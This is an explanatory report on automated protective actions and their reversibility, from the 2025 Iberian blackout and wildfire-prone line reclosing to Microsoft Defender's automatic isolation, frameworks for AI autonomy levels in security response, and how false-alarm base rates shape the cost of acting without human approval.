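Protective relays disconnect a generator or line from the power grid when its voltage, current or frequency passes a limit. This puts the equipment in a safe state, but it can be dangerous for everyone else because the rest of the grid then has to manage without it.

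On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power after a series of such disconnections. A panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators investigated. Its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), published by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission grid operators, concludes that several interacting factors caused the outage. The blackout was the first in Europe to result from a cascade of disconnections due to high voltage.

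A grid's voltage depends partly on reactive power, which moves back and forth between the grid and connected equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. Many of Spain's generators were absorbing it, so when one disconnected, the voltage rose and could cause the next to disconnect.

Operators had just calmed power oscillations across the grid, partly by reducing exports and reconnecting lines. These measures also raised the voltage. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes how the voltage then rose further as wind and solar plants reduced their output. Under Spanish rules, these plants absorbed reactive power in proportion to the electricity they produced, so they absorbed less just when more absorption was needed to limit the voltage.

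| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnects in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

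The first and last of these trips were 27 seconds apart. Asking people to confirm each disconnection would have been impractical and could have left equipment exposed to damaging voltages. Better limits on automatic disconnection would have been more useful. According to Power Magazine, the panel found that some generators had relays set to disconnect below the voltage that the rules required them to tolerate. Some also disconnected instantly, when a short delay would have let a brief spike pass. The implanted defibrillators that waited before treating a fast heartbeat avoided unnecessary action in a similar way.

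Even correct settings left little room for error. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts at times, and generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. The limit elsewhere in Europe was 420. *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, in Modern Power Systems, reports that the high-voltage grid was at 417.9 kilovolts when the Granada transformer tripped. The relay was responding to the voltage on the transformer's other side.

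The relays were also not independent. If 100 power stations each had an independent 1% chance of a spurious trip during some period, the chance that ten or more would trip would be less than one in a million. But a voltage rise across the region could trip many of them at once, and an engineer who assesses each relay separately would miss most of this danger.

Spain also had shunt reactors, large coils that could have lowered the voltage by absorbing reactive power. Operators switch them on and off by hand, and had disconnected some a few minutes earlier, when the voltage was low. At 12:32, about 58% of the shunt reactors' capacity was connected, and the operators had no time to connect the rest.

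The grid's automation therefore covered the wrong action, at least judged by reversibility. Operators had to connect the shunt reactors manually, although they could switch a reactor back off if they had connected it by mistake. Power stations disconnected automatically, and the combined effect was very hard to undo. The panel recommended controlling the shunt reactors automatically, checking relay settings, and investigating unexpected trips during normal operation.

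Emergency automation did not stop the collapse either. Both countries had systems that disconnect customers when the frequency falls, a sign that generation is too low for demand. These systems worked as designed, but they could not correct the high voltage.

Restoring power after the blackout took much longer than losing it. Portugal's grid was fully restored shortly after midnight and Spain's transmission grid at about 4 a.m. Several attempts to restart parts of Spain from their own power stations failed, and those areas had to wait for electricity from their neighbours. Each generator's disconnection may have been easy to reverse by itself, but the generator needed a working grid to reconnect to.

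### Reconnecting a power line

Power lines are an exception to the rule that equipment should stay off until a person resets it. Many faults on overhead lines are brief, such as when lightning causes a spark between the wires or a branch touches one and falls away. In automatic reclosing, a circuit breaker disconnects the line, waits a fraction of a second or longer, and reconnects it. If the fault has gone, customers notice only a flicker. If it persists, the breaker disconnects again and, after a set number of attempts, stays open until someone intervenes.

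In wet weather, a failed attempt to reconnect a line usually does little harm. But if the line has fallen onto dry grass, reconnecting it can produce more sparks and start a fire. The same command can therefore do irreversible harm when there is dry grass and wind. Many utilities disable reclosing when the wildfire risk is high, and send workers to inspect the line before restoring power.

Whether a utility should reclose a line can depend heavily on the weather. Suppose waiting for an inspection costs customers an average of $50,000, and reclosing avoids that cost 80% of the time, for an average saving of $40,000. A serious fire would cost $100 million. If reclosing starts one such fire in a million attempts in wet weather, the expected fire damage is $100 per attempt, and the utility should reclose. If reclosing starts one in a thousand attempts on a hot, windy day, the expected damage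 is $100,000 per attempt, and the utility should wait.

The utility can vary the action envelope with the season, the type of line and the day's danger. After the 2009 bushfires killed 173 people in the Australian state of Victoria, a royal commission recommended disabling reclosing on single-wire rural lines during the six most dangerous weeks of each fire season. For certain larger lines, it recommended allowing only one reclosing attempt on days when the authorities had banned outdoor fires.

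Even with reclosing disabled, the original fault can start a fire, and a longer power cut can endanger people who rely on electric medical equipment. A utility that turns reclosing off should therefore plan for faster inspections and find out which customers can't safely go without power for long.

### Adding AI to industrial control

Relays and safety instrumented systems follow fixed rules that engineers can test against known limits. Systems that learn from data are harder to predict. CISA and eight other bodies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* on 3 December 2025. It gives voluntary guidance on using such systems in operational technology, meaning computers that monitor or control physical equipment.

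The agencies are most definite about large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They say such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, partly because they may produce plausible but false information. The agencies also warn that AI may respond too slowly for industrial control, become less accurate as a plant changes, and make decisions that engineers can't explain when they investigate a fault.

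More generally, the agencies advise operators of critical infrastructure to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. If an AI system only makes recommendations, staff can review them through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. If it directly changes the control logic, the agencies recommend points at which a person must step in, triggered by a safety threshold, a reading from a different sensor or a change in the state of the plant. They caution that problems can otherwise grow before operators notice.

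The guidance gives a fictional example of AI that predicts an industrial generator's failure 30 days in advance. A maintenance worker has plenty of time to inspect the generator before anyone replaces a part. Confirmation is much less useful when a wrong command could damage the generator within seconds. By ONR's reasoning, the main protection in that case should be a conventional safety system with fixed limits, rather than people, and it should act automatically whether the dangerous command came from a person or from AI.

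The agencies also recommend preparing for the AI to fail. An operator should set performance and safety thresholds below which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control, and staff should know how to bypass or replace the AI. The fallback needs to work without disrupting critical operations, so the plant's emergency procedures should cover the new ways the combined system could fail.

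The agencies warn that staff who rely on AI may forget how to run the plant by hand. They recommend training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature or what they can see and hear. They also advise comparing the number of false alarms with the number of real faults, because false alarms can distract operators or cause needless shutdowns.

For AI that only analyses data, the agencies prefer that the plant send the data out without giving the AI system lasting access to the control network. This also limits how far a mistake or an intrusion in the office network can spread. The guidance sets no minimum response time for people and no maximum error rate for AI. A plant that follows it would still have to work out, as ONR requires of nuclear sites, whether the person at each intervention point has enough time to understand the problem and act.

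## Which security responses can be undone?

Security software can disable an account or disconnect a computer within seconds, but undoing this may take another person, another tool and several hours. Some of the damage may remain even then. An engineer has to know what it takes to undo each response, and what damage may remain, before deciding which ones the software may carry out without confirmation.

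### Undoing each response

Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device* and *Take response actions on a file* give the steps for undoing many of Defender's responses. Other products may differ. The times in the table are rough because finding the right person often takes longer than giving the command.

| Response | How to undo it | Who can do so | Typical time | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
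| Block an address until a set time | Remove the block or let it expire | An analyst, or nobody if it expires | Minutes, or until expiry | Lost orders and messages |
| Isolate a device | Release it from the console, or run a script on the device | An analyst, or an administrator for the script | Minutes, or hours if someone has to reach the device | Missed deadlines and transactions |
| Disable an account | Enable it again | An analyst or account administrator | Minutes | Missed work, failed automatic jobs |
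| End sessions | Sign in again, although the old session is gone | The user | Minutes | Unsaved work, half-finished transactions, lost evidence in memory |
| Quarantine a file | Run a restore command on each device | An administrator | Minutes per device | Interrupted programs and their unsaved work |
| Reset a password | Set another new password | The user or the help desk | Minutes to hours | Failures in programs that stored the old password |
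| Delete files or wipe a device | Restore a backup or rebuild the device | An administrator | Hours to days | Lost recent work, destroyed evidence |

An expiry time suits a block on an IP address particularly well because internet providers reassign addresses. An address that an attacker used on Monday may belong to an innocent customer by Friday. A password reset is different because nobody should restore the old password if an attacker might know it. Giving the user a new password compensates for the reset but doesn't restore the original state.

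Quarantining a file can be hard to undo. When Defender quarantines a file, it also stops programs running from it and deletes persistent data such as registry keys, which store Windows settings. One quarantine order can cover up to 1,000 devices, but an administrator has to run the restore command on each one. At three minutes per device, restoring all 1,000 would take 50 hours unless the company automated it. The command also restores every file that the company's custom blocks quarantined on that device in the past 30 days, so correcting one mistake could bring back a malicious file.

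Defender can also "contain" a user. The account stays enabled, but protected computers block it from connecting over the network by the methods attackers commonly use. Defender also closes the user's remote desktop sessions and every program running in them. Containment ends automatically within five days. Ending it sooner requires the Global Administrator role. Microsoft advises customers to reserve that role for emergencies, so most analysts have no authority to lift a restriction that the software can impose.

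A device's network settings can make isolation hard to undo. Microsoft warns that devices that reach the internet through a web proxy may not recover from isolation, and recommends selective isolation for them. A device that sends all its traffic through a VPN, an encrypted link to the company's network, can't reach Microsoft Defender's cloud service once isolated. The emergency release script runs only on certain versions of Windows and expires after three days. An engineer should test the release on a computer with the same proxy and VPN settings that employees use.

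### How Defender decides to act

Microsoft calls the feature that isolated the QNET laptop automatic attack disruption. Microsoft describes three stages:

1. Defender combines signals from computers, accounts, email and cloud applications into a single incident.
2. It identifies the devices and accounts that the attacker controls and is using to spread the attack.
3. It contains or disables them.

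Combining signals helps because one unusual event is often harmless. For example, an employee may sign in from another country while on holiday. If the same account then starts forwarding its email to a stranger and changing hundreds of files, an attack is much more likely.

Microsoft first runs a new detector in audit mode, where it makes decisions but doesn't carry them out, and then releases it gradually. Automatic isolation is still in preview and is aimed at workstations, not servers, according to iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint*.

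An analyst can release a device earlier or re-enable a disabled account from the incident's page. Microsoft advises completing the investigation first, because releasing a device too early could let the attacker continue. The analyst also needs to know which restrictions are still in force. Defender's Action center lists past actions but doesn't show whether each one still applies. A newer view, also in preview, shows this.

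Customers can exclude particular users, device groups and network addresses from automatic action. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* describes a "Semi" level at which remediation actions, such as removing a suspicious file, need a person's approval. Microsoft explains elsewhere that attack disruption can still act without approval at that level, so choosing "Semi" does not keep a person in charge of every response. The "no automated response" setting prevents automatic containment, but it also turns off automated investigation for the devices it covers.

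### What does 99% precision promise?

Microsoft measures its containment detectors' precision at 99% on real customers' data. At that rate, a company with five automatic isolations a year could expect a mistaken one about every 20 years, and a company with 500 could expect about five a year.

These are averages, and a particular company may do much worse. Suppose Defender isolates 10,000 devices across all its customers and 100 of the isolations are mistakes, so 99% are correct. If ten companies with unusual software account for 100 of the isolations and 50 of the mistakes, half of the isolations at those companies are wrong.

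Precision also depends on how common attacks are. Suppose attackers strike one device in 100,000 on a given day and the software detects 90% of these attacks. To reach 99% precision, it must raise false alarms on no more than about one in 11 million healthy devices per day. At a company where attacks are ten times rarer, the same software would have a precision of about 91%.

The figure also depends on who decides whether a detection was correct. Microsoft judges this using machine learning models, evidence from its different products, and classification by experts. If an unusual but legitimate program misleads both the detector and the models that check it, Microsoft may count the mistake as a correct detection. A company can reduce this uncertainty by asking the owner of each isolated device what was running and keeping its own record.

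Even a correct detection doesn't prove that isolation was necessary, because the antivirus software may already have stopped the attack, just as some abnormal heart rhythms end before a defibrillator treats them. The figure also omits how long each mistaken isolation lasted and what harm it caused.

By the earlier cost comparison, isolating a laptop without asking was worthwhile above 1.2%, so 99% is a very strict standard. But Microsoft also has to consider what customers will tolerate. It acknowledges that security teams may hesitate to allow automatic action because it can disrupt their business. If a detector often isolated healthy laptops, customers might turn the feature off, as pilots did with warning systems that interfered too often.

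### Should critical servers be exempt?

Vendors disagree about exclusions. Microsoft advises against them because they make attack disruption less effective. The security company Trend Micro recommends excluding critical devices from certain responses because acting on those devices could obstruct important services.

On its community site, Microsoft argues that critical systems produce fewer harmless events that look suspicious, so a detection there is more likely to be real. It describes an attack in which Defender protected the login servers it covered while those using another company's product were encrypted. This is one case chosen by the vendor. The argument about harmless events is plausible, but it doesn't account for the greater harm a mistake would do on a server that everyone needs.

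Defender restricts critical servers instead of isolating them. It identifies the server's role and blocks only certain ports (numbered channels for different kinds of traffic) and directions of communication. A server that checks employees' passwords could then keep doing so while Defender blocked the channels an attacker was using to reach other machines. Restricting a server by mistake disrupts less than isolating it by mistake, but an attacker may find a channel that is still open.

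### Ghanem's five criteria

A company that writes its own rules needs a way to decide which responses can be automatic. Ghanem proposes five criteria:

- **Consequence** is the severity of the harm if the action is wrong.
- **Reversibility** is whether people can undo the action, and how quickly. Ghanem considers this the most important criterion.
- **Time-criticality** compares the time available for the decision with the time a competent person needs to review it.
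- **Verifiability** is whether something independent of the system that acts can check the relevant facts. A fixed test usually counts for more than a second AI model, which may share the first one's errors.
- **Adversarial exposure** is whether an attacker can influence the information behind the action, or whether the action changes the defences themselves.

Together, these determine the highest level of autonomy an action may have.

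| Highest level | What the machine may do | When this applies |
|---|---|---|
| L4 | Act with nobody supervising | Undo is fast and automatic, a mistake would do little harm, an independent check exists, and attackers have little influence |
| L3 | Act within an action envelope while a person supervises | Review would take too long, and undo is easy or an independent check is good. Also applies if only one L4 condition is missing |
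| L2 | Act after a person approves | A mistake would be serious or hard to undo, and there is time for an informed review |
| L1 | Recommend an action | No good independent check exists, and a mistake would be serious or attackers have influence |

At L0, a person does the work. People also always decide whether to change the action envelope, disable a control or replace a model.

For fast responses, Ghanem relies on an action envelope. A manager could, for example, let the software block up to 50 outside addresses at a time, for no more than an hour each. The software could then act in milliseconds, and a supervisor could stop it and later review a sample of the blocks. Ghanem assigns this kind of blocking to L3.

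Isolating a production server, one the business is actively using, is at L3 only if automatic restoration exists and someone has tested it. Otherwise it is at L2 and needs approval, but an attack may finish before anyone can review the action. Ghanem holds that the machine may not take an action outside the envelope without approval, even when the action can't wait, so the server stays connected.

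Waiting for a person to approve isolating a server can be more expensive than isolating it immediately. Suppose an attack on the server would cost $500,000 and a mistaken isolation $100,000. If all the damage would happen before a person answered, isolating the server immediately would have the lower expected cost whenever the probability of an attack was above about 17%. A company that follows Ghanem's rule should therefore test automatic restoration before an attack, so that the rule allows the software to act without confirmation.

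The framework is also unclear about irreversible actions. Ghanem defines the envelope as containing reversible actions, but the table's condition for L3 can be met by a good independent check instead of an easy undo. Read literally, this could allow software to wipe a laptop if the evidence was strong and time was short. It is safer to read the condition as requiring both, since even a very accurate check will sometimes be wrong.

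Ghanem argues for the framework but does not test it experimentally. He leaves each organisation to decide what counts as "low" or "high", so two companies could apply the same criteria to the same server and reach different answers. The framework's main value is that they would have to write down where they disagreed.

### A reversal script for every action

*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, September 2026) describes a system that prepares a way to undo its actions before it takes them. It is designed to find attackers who use stolen passwords to move from one computer to another. One AI model summarises recent logins around a suspicious computer, a second chooses what to investigate, and a language model explains the result to an analyst.

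SENTINEL-RL sorts its actions into three tiers:

1. It looks up information without asking.
2. It takes reversible measures, such as quarantining a mailbox, after another AI model has checked the reasoning.
3. It waits for a person's approval before irreversible measures, such as wiping data.

In this design, each proposed action comes with a script that an analyst can run with one click to reverse it. The system also simulates the action first on a simplified copy of the network. This could reveal, for example, that isolating a particular server would leave the company unable to translate website names into addresses.

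Writing the undo script in advance saves the analyst from working out how to reverse an action during an emergency. But the script can become outdated. If the software disables an account on Monday and the employee leaves the company on Tuesday, a script that re-enables the account on Wednesday would restore a former employee's access. The script should first check whether anyone has changed the account since the software disabled it. Microsoft warns that a company's own automation may also undo the response by regularly re-enabling the accounts of all current employees, including one that Defender disabled during an attack.

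Vallabhaneni and colleagues also count ending a live session as reversible. The user can sign in again, but no script can recover an unsaved document or a half-completed payment. Blocking only new sessions would avoid this loss, but an attacker who is already connected could continue.

In tests on recorded logins from Los Alamos National Laboratory, 91% of the system's detections were correct, and it found 87% of the simulated attackers' activity. The system took a median of 6.3 seconds to produce a recommendation, not counting the time an analyst would need to read it. The paper reports no tests of the reversal scripts.

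The design is also inconsistent about when a person must approve an action. Vallabhaneni and colleagues let second-tier measures run automatically in one place but require approval for any change to the infrastructure in another. They also put disconnecting a computer in the third tier, along with wiping data, so SENTINEL-RL would not have isolated the QNET laptop by itself.

### Does isolating a computer need approval?

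Waghmare and Sufi would also require approval, because their class R3 covers every change to access or availability. Microsoft's software isolates workstations without human approval, which Ghanem would allow if the company had tested automatic restoration.

The case for requiring human approval is that isolation immediately interrupts someone's work, and the software may have no data showing whether that person is writing a report or monitoring a patient. An administrator may also have to lift the isolation, perhaps after the person has missed a deadline.

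However, waiting for human confirmation gives an attack time to do more harm, and the reviewer may miss a mistake anyway, as most testers in Anthropic's experiment did. A timed release also weakens the objection about recovery, because the device reconnects automatically.

Much of the disagreement arises because the rules address different situations. Waghmare and Sufi wrote theirs for AI agents doing ordinary work, such as changing who can open a shared folder. Waiting ten minutes for approval of such a change usually does little harm. Defender acts when it detects a likely attack already under way.

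The earlier cost formula shows how much this matters. Suppose an attack is 99% likely and would cost $50,000, and asking a perfect reviewer costs $20.

| Share of the damage that occurs during the wait | Acting is cheaper if a mistaken isolation costs less than |
|---|---|
| None | $2,000 |
| 1% | $51,500 |
| 30% | About $1.5 million |

If waiting does no harm, asking a person first is better for any computer that would cost more than $2,000 to isolate by mistake. If even 1% of the damage happens during the wait, isolating automatically is better for nearly every office laptop.

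Waghmare and Sufi's system allows for this, because an operator who records a reason can lower the class of such an action. A company could keep R3 as the default and make an exception for ordinary laptops on which it had tested timed release. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that R3 treats access and availability as a single category, and they did not test how well people can undo the removal of access.

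To settle the question for its own computers, a company would need to measure:

- how much damage real attacks do before an analyst answers
- how many false alarms analysts reject, and how many real attacks they reject by mistake
- how long a mistaken isolation lasts, including the time before anyone notices it
- what that interruption costs the people who use the device

Audit mode would provide some of this evidence safely. The software could record each device it would have isolated, and analysts could judge the same alerts without seeing its decision. Drills on spare laptops would show how long it takes to release a device. A randomised trial across many companies, like the one that changed defibrillator settings, would provide better evidence. If mistaken isolations lasted for days and waiting did little harm, Waghmare and Sufi's rule would be better, even for laptops.

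### What do governments recommend?

Official guidance supports automating some responses but doesn't use reversibility to decide which. NIST, the US standards agency, suggests in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) that organisations consider automating some containment. Its examples are quarantining malicious software, moving an infected computer to an isolated network for repair, and stopping an infected container (a packaged program that runs separately from others). It suggests the same for some eradication, the stage that removes the attacker's access. Its examples of eradication include deleting malicious software and disabling breached accounts.

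NIST suggests considering automation, but it recommends more strongly that staff be able to choose containment and eradication measures manually, instead of or in addition to the automatic ones. This preserves human control without requiring confirmation of every action.

NIST also advises considering how long each containment measure should last. An emergency fix might need to be removed within hours, a temporary one within two weeks, and another might be permanent. Deciding this at the start gives the team a date for reviewing the restriction, so a temporary block doesn't remain because everyone has forgotten it. For recovery, NIST recommends checking backups for signs of compromise before using them, and considering whether to restore everything or only the affected files.

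Australia's cyber security agency, ASD's ACSC, gives more specific warnings in *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025). A SIEM collects and analyses security records from across a network, and a SOAR responds automatically by following prepared "playbooks". The US agency CISA collaborated on the advice and released it as *Guidance for SIEM and SOAR Implementation*.

The agencies warn that a poorly configured SOAR may flag normal behaviour as an attack and disrupt services. They consider SOARs usually unsuitable for organisations without an experienced security team or an established SIEM. To recognise unusual activity, a team must first learn what is normal, which takes at least several weeks. If an attacker is already inside the network, the team may accept the attacker's activity as normal.

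ASD's ACSC therefore recommends regular exercises to test whether the system detects attacks and responds as intended. It also suggests involving developers and legal or compliance staff in deciding what to automate, because security staff may not know which customer service depends on an obscure server. The agencies say automation can match the speed of automated attacks but will never replace the people who respond to incidents.

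This advice applies mainly to playbooks a company configures itself. Microsoft builds and tunes Defender's detectors centrally, so a small company can use them without writing its own. The company still needs someone who can recognise when a device has been isolated by mistake and release it.

### Do lessons from physical protection apply?

Unlike many industrial plants, networks rarely have one state that is safe for everyone. Disconnecting a hospital's computers could stop ransomware from spreading, but it could also prevent doctors from reading test results. A network is more like a drug pump, which may have to continue at a fixed rate when its sensor fails. Defender takes a similar approach by restricting critical servers only partially.

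Plant engineers also require a person to confirm a restart, while Defender's isolation ends by itself. Automatic release makes sense when a healthy laptop has been isolated and nobody has noticed, but for an infected laptop it has the same weakness as an automatic restart. Isolation stops suspicious network traffic even if the malicious program is still there, so the lack of such traffic is not good evidence that reconnecting the laptop is safe. A company could set the software to alert an analyst well before the timer expires, so that the analyst can extend the isolation.

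Requiring independent sensors to agree also helps in security, but independence is harder to achieve there. If the two detection engines at QNET relied on the same record of what the laptop was doing, an unusual but legitimate program could have misled them both. A stronger check would use a different kind of evidence, for example by phoning the employee to ask whether she had opened the file. A call takes time, so it is more useful for deciding whether to wipe or release the laptop than whether to isolate it.

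Physical protection systems mostly respond to faults and accidents, but a security system faces an opponent who can learn its rules and may provoke a response on purpose. A company therefore can't assume that last year's false alarm rate will still hold.

As the Iberian blackout showed, equipment may depend on the system it has just left. Isolating a server that runs Microsoft's Hyper-V, which lets one machine host several virtual computers, also cuts off all of those computers. If one of them checks administrators' passwords, the administrators may be unable to sign in to the console used to reconnect the server. The company should keep an emergency account and a route to the console that don't depend on any server the software can isolate, and practise using them with the Hyper-V server disconnected.

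## What do false alarms cost when a system acts on them?

Harmless events vastly outnumber attacks, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Software that acts on every alarm may do more damage than the attackers.

### Why most detections can be wrong

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes a hypothetical network of a few dozen workstations that logs a million records a day. Two intrusions occur each day, and each leaves traces in about ten records, so about 20 of the million records are evidence of an intrusion. A detector that flags 99% of those 20 records and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others would still produce about 1,000 false alarms a day, compared with about 20 correct ones.

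| | Events per day | Flagged per day |
|---|---|---|
| Part of an attack | 20 | About 20 |
| Harmless | 999,980 | About 1,000 |

The detector's precision is about 2%, even though it judges 99.9% of harmless events correctly. Someone who expects most of its alarms to be real is committing the base-rate fallacy, which means ignoring how rare the danger is. If b is the share of events that belong to attacks, d the share of those that the detector flags, and f the share of harmless events that it flags, then:

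precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

Catching more attacks would hardly raise the detector's precision, which would still be about 2% if it flagged all 20 attack events. To reach 99%, it could make only one false detection every five days, so f would have to fall by a factor of 5,000, from 0.1% to about 2 in 10 million.

Even if an analyst had to confirm each response, most responses would still be to false alarms. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test for AI systems that investigate security alerts, estimates that experienced analysts recognise 85% to 90% of real attacks and reject 70% to 80% of false alarms. At the midpoints of those ranges, analysts reviewing this detector's output would approve about 17 real detections and 250 false ones a day, raising precision to only about 6.5%.

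### When a second signal helps

A second detector can help much more if it makes different mistakes. Before any detection, the odds that an event belongs to an attack are about 1 to 50,000. A flag from the first detector multiplies those odds by d/f, which is 990, to about 1 to 50. If a second detector is equally accurate and its errors are independent, its flag multiplies the odds by 990 again, to about 20 to 1. Software that acted only when both detectors agreed would make about one false detection a day, with a precision of 95%, and would still catch 98% of the attack events.

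If a tenth of each detector's false alarms had a cause that triggers both, such as a nightly backup that looks like ransomware, both would flag about 100 of the same harmless events a day, and precision would fall to 16%. Shared faults weaken voting among a plant's sensors in the same way.

Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested five signals, alone and in combination, on eight sets of alerts. The signals were an alert's official severity, how many alerts the same computer or user had produced at about that time, how many different kinds those included, how rare the alert's own kind was, and whether it recurred at regular intervals. When one real and one false alert were picked at random, severity alone ranked the real one higher 72% of the time, the best single signal 87%, and all five together 92%.

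The gain over the best single score is small, possibly because all five scores describe the same alerts and so overlap. Unlike precision, the 92% doesn't depend on how rare attacks are, so a company with very few attacks could get the same 92% and still find mostly false alarms near the top of its ranking.

Linking signals about the same person can also help. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated a company with 200 employees and compared detectors that were each allowed ten false alarms a day. Linking alerts across related people, devices and services raised the share of attacks found from 62% to 81% for attacks that touched several systems. In another test, removing the list of which device belonged to whom raised false alarms from 31 to 51 a day, because the software then treated a person's laptop and account as unrelated.

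### False alarms in a real security team

*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examines network alerts at a US supercomputing centre. The table shows what caused the 14.4 million alerts between December 2020 and July 2022, about 25,000 a day.

| Cause | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Successful attack | 0.01% |
| Failed attack | 27.4% |
| Harmless activity that matched a rule | 48.9% |
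| Unknown | 23.7% |

The third group consists of what security teams call benign triggers, where a rule works as written but there is no danger. For example, a rule may report an outdated encryption key on a server that the centre is about to retire. The security staff interviewed for *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) also attributed most of their false alarms to benign triggers. A more accurate rule can't always prevent these, because it may lack information that only the staff have.

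The centre had also let a router block some addresses without human confirmation. The router handled 44.9% of all alerts this way, and about two in five of those alerts were benign triggers. Some came from security companies scanning the network with permission. Blocking a scanner by mistake does little harm, so the centre could accept a precision of roughly 60%, which would be intolerable for disabling employees' accounts.

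Leaving the rest to people also delayed the response to a real attack. In November 2021 an attacker took over a server, which set off its first alert at 3:44 a.m. An analyst disconnected it at 7:11. By then the server had produced about 1,100 alerts, while the average machine produces 0.14 in four hours. Software that acted on such an extreme cluster of alerts could have responded hours earlier with little risk of a mistake.

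Yang and colleagues studied one centre with an unusually open network, so other organisations may have quite different proportions. They also examined only network alerts. Four of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022 set off no useful network alerts, so a detector with a high rate of false alarms can still miss attacks.

### What a false action costs

When a system acts on a false alarm, it interrupts someone's work, and someone else has to notice the mistake and repair it. Other people may also suffer, such as a customer whose order never arrives or a patient who receives a needless shock from a defibrillator. Restarting a plant after an unnecessary automatic shutdown carries its own risk of an accident. People also lose trust in the system and may switch it off, as fighter pilots did with warnings that interfered too often.

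The harm from false alarms can grow faster than their number. The detector in Axelsson's network would have a precision of about 2%, above the 1.2% threshold calculated earlier for isolating a laptop without asking. But if the network had 50 computers, 1,000 false isolations a day would mean about 20 for each computer. The threshold was calculated on the assumption that someone lifted each mistaken isolation after four hours, so with 20 a day, every computer would always be offline.

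The analysts would also fall behind. If each release took ten minutes, 1,000 releases a day would take 167 hours of work. A team of five would end each day with a longer queue, and each mistaken isolation would last longer than the one before. The cost formula treats every alert separately, so it is reliable only while false actions are rare enough for staff to repair them promptly.

### The cry-wolf effect

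People who have heard many false alarms may respond more slowly to the next one, or not at all, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested this effect on 52 volunteers, mostly recruited through university computing courses and mailing lists. Each volunteer played a junior analyst and judged 50 alarms about users who seemed to have logged in from two distant cities in less time than it takes to travel between them. In one group, 25 of the alarms were false, compared with 43 in the other.

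| Median result | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks recognised | 83% | 86% |
| Escalated alarms that were real | 80% | 33% |
| Time for the whole task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The difference in attacks recognised could easily be due to chance. Most of the fall from 80% to 33% is explained by the second group seeing so few real attacks, not by worse judgment. If that group had judged each alarm as well as the first, only about 40% of the alarms it escalated would have been real, and its actual average was 42%. Both groups judged about three-quarters of the alarms correctly.

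The volunteers therefore became slower but not less accurate. But they worked for less than an hour, were not told how reliable the alarms were, and never learned whether they had been right. Analysts who spend months dealing with false alarms may behave differently. The researchers also review earlier experiments, in which people who were told that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time obeyed it about that often. Another earlier experiment found that people became worse at spotting malicious emails as these became rarer, and the effect was clear when about 1% were malicious.

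When software acts by itself, ignoring a false alarm doesn't undo the action. An isolated laptop, for example, stays isolated. People are more likely to weaken the protection. One common way is to add an exclusion, which tells a detection rule to ignore a particular program or user. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) traced nine years of changes to Sigma, a large public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years later.

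Many exclusions should stay in place because the program that caused the false alarm, such as a backup program, is still harmless. But maintainers apparently didn't check the riskiest exclusions first, since exclusions lasted about as long in rules that were the collection's only protection against an attack technique as in other rules. An exclusion immediately improves a rule's precision, but the attacks it hides don't appear in any statistic. A company could give every exclusion an expiry date, so someone has to decide whether it is still needed.

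Better rules can reduce the need for exclusions. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of network detection rules at a security centre, found that rules that didn't distinguish successful attacks from failed ones caused significantly more work. The centre reduced the workload without losing coverage.

### Comparing the damage with the response

*Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response* (Lee, Fan and colleagues, 2002) proposed including such costs in the detector's design. It assigned each attack a damage cost and each response a response cost. Its *Cost Models* section describes an event by the type of attack, how far it has progressed and which machine it targets, so the same attack can have a high damage cost on a payroll server and a low one on a spare laptop.

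In this model, the system responds only if the damage cost is at least as high as the response cost. The total cost depends on what happens:

| Outcome | Cost |
|---|---|
| The system misses an attack | All the damage |
| It detects an attack and responds | The response, plus any damage already done |
| It detects an attack that isn't worth a response | All the damage |
| It responds to a false alarm | The response, plus a penalty for disrupting legitimate work |
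| It correctly ignores a harmless event | None |

Running the detector is an additional cost. Under this rule, the system wouldn't spend $200 to stop an attack that could do only $50 of damage, even if the attack were certain.

The rule can still approve responses that lose money, because it compares the two costs as if the detection were correct. It would approve wiping a laptop for $20,000 to prevent $50,000 of damage. But at 2% precision, wiping prevents an average of only $1,000 of damage per detection. The earlier cost comparison avoids this mistake by multiplying the damage by the probability of an attack. Adding up the costs in the table would also reveal the problem, but only if attacks are as rare in the test data as they are in practice.

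Acting on every signal from an intrusion detector is expensive when few users are attackers, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* therefore proposes that the system wait for a calculated time before it acts. This works if further signals arrive during the wait and the attack does its damage slowly.

### Do automated defenders act too often?

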